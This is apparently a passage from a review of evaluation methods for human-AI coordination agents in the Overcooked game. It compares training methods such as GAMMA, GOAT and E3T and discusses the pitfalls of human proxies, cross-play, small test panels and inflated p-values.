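Among the agents trained without GAMMA, the one that used human recordings came first in Multi-Strategy Counter but third in Counter Circuit. The difference probably comes from which strategies the training partners covered. CoMeDi disfavors combinations of strategies that lead to dead ends, and combining onion and tomato strategies can leave a pot that nobody can rescue. It therefore never produced partners who use tomatoes, as people do, and its agent had no practice with them. Even just 38 recordings of people making both soups fill this gap.

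The best agent in both kitchens was trained using simulated partners and human recordings together. According to Liang and colleagues' table, it beat the best agent trained without GAMMA by 20% in Counter Circuit and 9% in Multi-Strategy Counter, though the 9% lead is not statistically significant (p = .43). These leads are smaller than the 60% and 43% that Liang and colleagues claim over the most competitive alternatives.

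Retraining on a small set of recordings can also hurt performance. In an earlier round of tests with people, a version that retrained the whole generative model on the recordings scored 92 in Counter Circuit but only 34 in Multi-Strategy Counter. The researchers suspect that the model had memorized the few games it was given. A version that retrained only the part that produces actions avoided this problem, scoring 83 in Counter Circuit and 104 in Multi-Strategy Counter.

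Other groups have not reproduced GAMMA's advantage over maximum-entropy training. In Kang and colleagues' trial, maximum-entropy agents made 2.1 deliveries per game with people and GAMMA agents made 1.4. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, maximum entropy also scored higher than GAMMA in the Pipeline kitchen with one person. The choice of kitchens may explain why these results differ from the original ones. GAMMA's only significant gain over maximum entropy was in the kitchen with two recipes, which has more strategies to cover, and the later trials used kitchens with one recipe. But the groups also trained their own versions of both methods, so implementation could explain the difference equally well.

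Some of the reported p-values are implausibly small. The GOAT trial had 40 participants who played six games each, or about 20 games per agent in each kitchen. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* reports p-values as small as 10⁻¹⁸¹. With so few independent games, a p-value that small would require a difference more than a thousand times its standard error. The tests probably treated repeated measurements from the same game as independent observations. GOAT's 38% lead in Multi-Strategy Counter may well be real, but the p-values provide little evidence that it would hold for other people. The GAMMA trial's p-values, as small as 10⁻¹¹³, are doubtful for the same reason.

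### Why people may prefer the lower-scoring partner

A high team score does not mean that people found the agent helpful. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) paired people with a rule-based agent and with one trained by Hu and colleagues' Other-Play method in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. Team scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based agent and generally viewed the learned one negatively.

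The team's score doesn't show who adapted, so an agent can score well because a person worked around its habits. It can also score well by working alone. One of Liang and colleagues' participants complained that the agent trained with imitations of people "did everything by himself", ignored onions left on the counter and got in the way. In Multi-Strategy Counter, that agent scored higher than any other trained without GAMMA. People gave better ratings to the GAMMA version trained on the same recordings, although it scored about 8 points less.

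Jha and colleagues found a similar split. E3T scored higher than cross-environment agents when paired with people, but people rated the cross-environment agents as more adaptive, less frustrating and more enjoyable. These agents also collided with people least often, and the researchers observed that they tended to get out of a person's way even when this lowered the score. An agent that goes along with a person's inefficient plan will also score lower than one that pursues its own. Whether yielding to people is a fault depends on what the designer wants. A restaurant may care mostly about the number of soups, while someone who uses a household robot may care more about cooking in their own way.

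The ratings on Jha and colleagues' seven questions were so closely related (Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect consistency) that they may mostly reflect one overall impression. An agent rated highest on all seven may therefore not have seven separate strengths.

Participants rated the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent as the most adaptive in its trial, and Zhang and colleagues looked for measurable signs of adaptation inside the network. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the agent's internal activity whether its simulated partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training. When they applied the classifier to games with people, the participants it placed in the late stage reported the most experience with Overcooked. The agent also changed its behavior according to its simulated partner's skill. In one situation, it finished filling a pot that needed one more onion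 if its partner was a beginner, but started filling the nearer pot if its partner was an expert.

Worst-case training protects only what the score measures. If U measures only deliveries, an agent can have an excellent worst-case score even if nobody wants to work with it. A designer could subtract points for collisions or for blocking a person's path, but would then have to decide how many soup deliveries should offset one collision.

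### Programs that stand in for people

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most development relies on substitutes. The most common is a human proxy, a program fitted to imitate recorded human play. Researchers usually build the test proxy from recordings they didn't use in training.

A proxy can blend people who behave differently. Suppose half of all people always go left, half always go right, and the proxy learns from their pooled recordings. If it considers only the current situation, it will go left with 50% probability in every round, which no real person does. One agent might always play ALONE with this proxy, while another opens with ALONE and then copies its partner's last move.

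| Agent, over ten rounds | Score with real people | Score with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| ALONE every round | 60 | 60 |
| ALONE once, then match | 96 | 51 |

The proxy reverses the ranking because matching works only if the partner has a habit to learn. A proxy that remembers earlier rounds could avoid this error. Proxies also stay the same from game to game, whereas Liang and colleagues' participants improved as they played.

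An agent trained with one proxy has an unfair advantage when tested with another. At the end of training in Counter Circuit, Liang and colleagues' best GAMMA agent scored no higher with a held-out proxy than the proxy-trained agent did. With people, the GAMMA method scored 91 and the proxy-trained method scored 54. The training and test proxies were made from different recordings, but they were the same kind of program and had similar weaknesses. GOAT also looked better with a proxy than with people, leading in both kitchens with the proxy but in only one with people.

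Language models are a newer substitute for human partners. *Beyond Partner Diversity* used GPT-5-mini to play partners told to be agreeable, extraverted or neurotic. GAMMA had a higher average score than maximum entropy with these partners, but maximum entropy scored higher with people in both settings for which the paper gives exact scores. The personalities were meant to produce different styles, such as waiting cautiously or taking the initiative, but a language model told to be neurotic may not hesitate where an anxious person would.

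Cross-play can be just as misleading. Kang and colleagues reported both cross-play scores and the number of deliveries in games with people. Each figure below is an average over the five standard kitchens.

| Method | Cross-play score | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
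| Maximum entropy | 108 | 2.1 |

State blocking has the highest cross-play score and made the most deliveries with people. Among the other methods, the order is nearly reversed, and the two with the lowest cross-play scores made the most deliveries. This is partly because self-play agents score about 500 in cross-play on Asymmetric Advantages, which greatly raises their average. But without that kitchen, Fictitious Co-Play still has the second-highest cross-play score and E3T the second-lowest. The comparison is rough because the deliveries may be the agent's own rather than the whole team's. Even so, a designer using cross-play to choose among the five older methods would have picked Fictitious Co-Play and rejected E3T, which made nearly twice as many deliveries with people.

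### How the choice of test partners favors a method

Like cross-play, a test panel is biased toward any method whose training partners resemble its members. In the small game, LEFT averages 7 points on a panel of seven left-types and three right-types, and ALONE averages 6. On a panel of four left-types and six right-types, LEFT averages 4 and ALONE still averages 6. Each developer could honestly report a win by testing with partners from their own generator.

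Kang and colleagues reduce this bias by also pairing each agent with partners from six methods and excluding the agent's own method from its average. Some partners are still familiar, because Fictitious Co-Play trains with self-play agents and the panel's self-play partners closely resemble them, even though they count as another method. State blocking won despite this advantage for Fictitious Co-Play, which makes its result more convincing. The panel excludes cross-environment agents because they receive information about the kitchen in a different format.

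Hand-written partners are useful because nobody trained them, but the person who writes them decides which behaviors the test covers. The *PopGen* kitchen test, for example, uses partners with fixed roles, so it gives little evidence about how an agent would play with people who change roles halfway through a game.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) propose a different use for hand-written tests, based on unit testing in software engineering, where programmers check small pieces of a program one at a time. The designer looks for unusual situations and partner behaviors, then checks whether the agent responds sensibly to each. For example, a test might put a motionless partner in the agent's path to the pot and check whether the agent finds another way there.

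Unit tests written for Overcooked were used to compare three proposals for making agents more robust, and they revealed effects that the average reward in validation games generally did not. A rare failure barely changes the average. If an agent gets stuck for an entire game once in every 50, its average falls by only 2%, less than the usual variation between training runs. A test that creates the situation on purpose will find the failure every time. However, unit tests can find only the failures that somebody thought to look for, so an agent that passes them all still needs to be tested with unfamiliar people.

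### How much a panel can prove

Suppose a designer tests an agent with n partners drawn at random from its future users, and the agent succeeds with all of them. The designer has to define success beforehand, for example as at least two deliveries in a game. If the agent fails with a share p of all users, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest share that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence makes this probability 5%:

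(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Partners tested, all successfully | Share of users the agent may still fail with |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 80 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger panels the limit is close to 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many partners. If the agent fails with one person out of 40, the limit rises from about 7% to about 11%.

The limits apply to one trained agent, but most trials test several agents per method, each from a different training run. Kang and colleagues drew each method's agents from five runs, so each agent played with about eight of the 40 participants in each kitchen. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but a designer who wants to release one of the agents has only those eight games per kitchen to judge it by. Even if all eight went well, the agent might fail with 31% of users in that kitchen.

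A small panel can also miss a minority of users. If 5% of users follow a rare convention, a random panel of 40 includes none of them 13% of the time, and a panel of ten includes none 60% of the time. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, ten people played alone with the agents and another 20 played in ten pairs. A test with ten people is enough to detect a large difference in average scores, but it can't establish that an agent works for nearly everyone.

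These calculations assume random sampling from the agent's future users, but research panels are rarely close to random samples. Jha and colleagues accepted only fluent English speakers and warn that this could affect how people play and how they judge the agents. The participants in *Beyond Partner Diversity* were between 20 and 35 years old, and 23 of the 30 were men. Liang and colleagues discarded data from people who failed an attention check, which is sensible for comparing agents, but an agent in ordinary use will also have inattentive partners.

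When researchers trained or wrote the test partners themselves, the formula can't be used to estimate how often an agent would fail with people. Thirteen successes with such partners would put an upper limit on the failure rate only among partners produced in the same way, and only if the researchers had picked them at random.

The limit for a particular group depends on how many of its members took part. About 6% of Liang and colleagues' 80 participants, or roughly five people, were 49 or older. Even if an agent had succeeded with all five, it might still fail with 45% of users that age.
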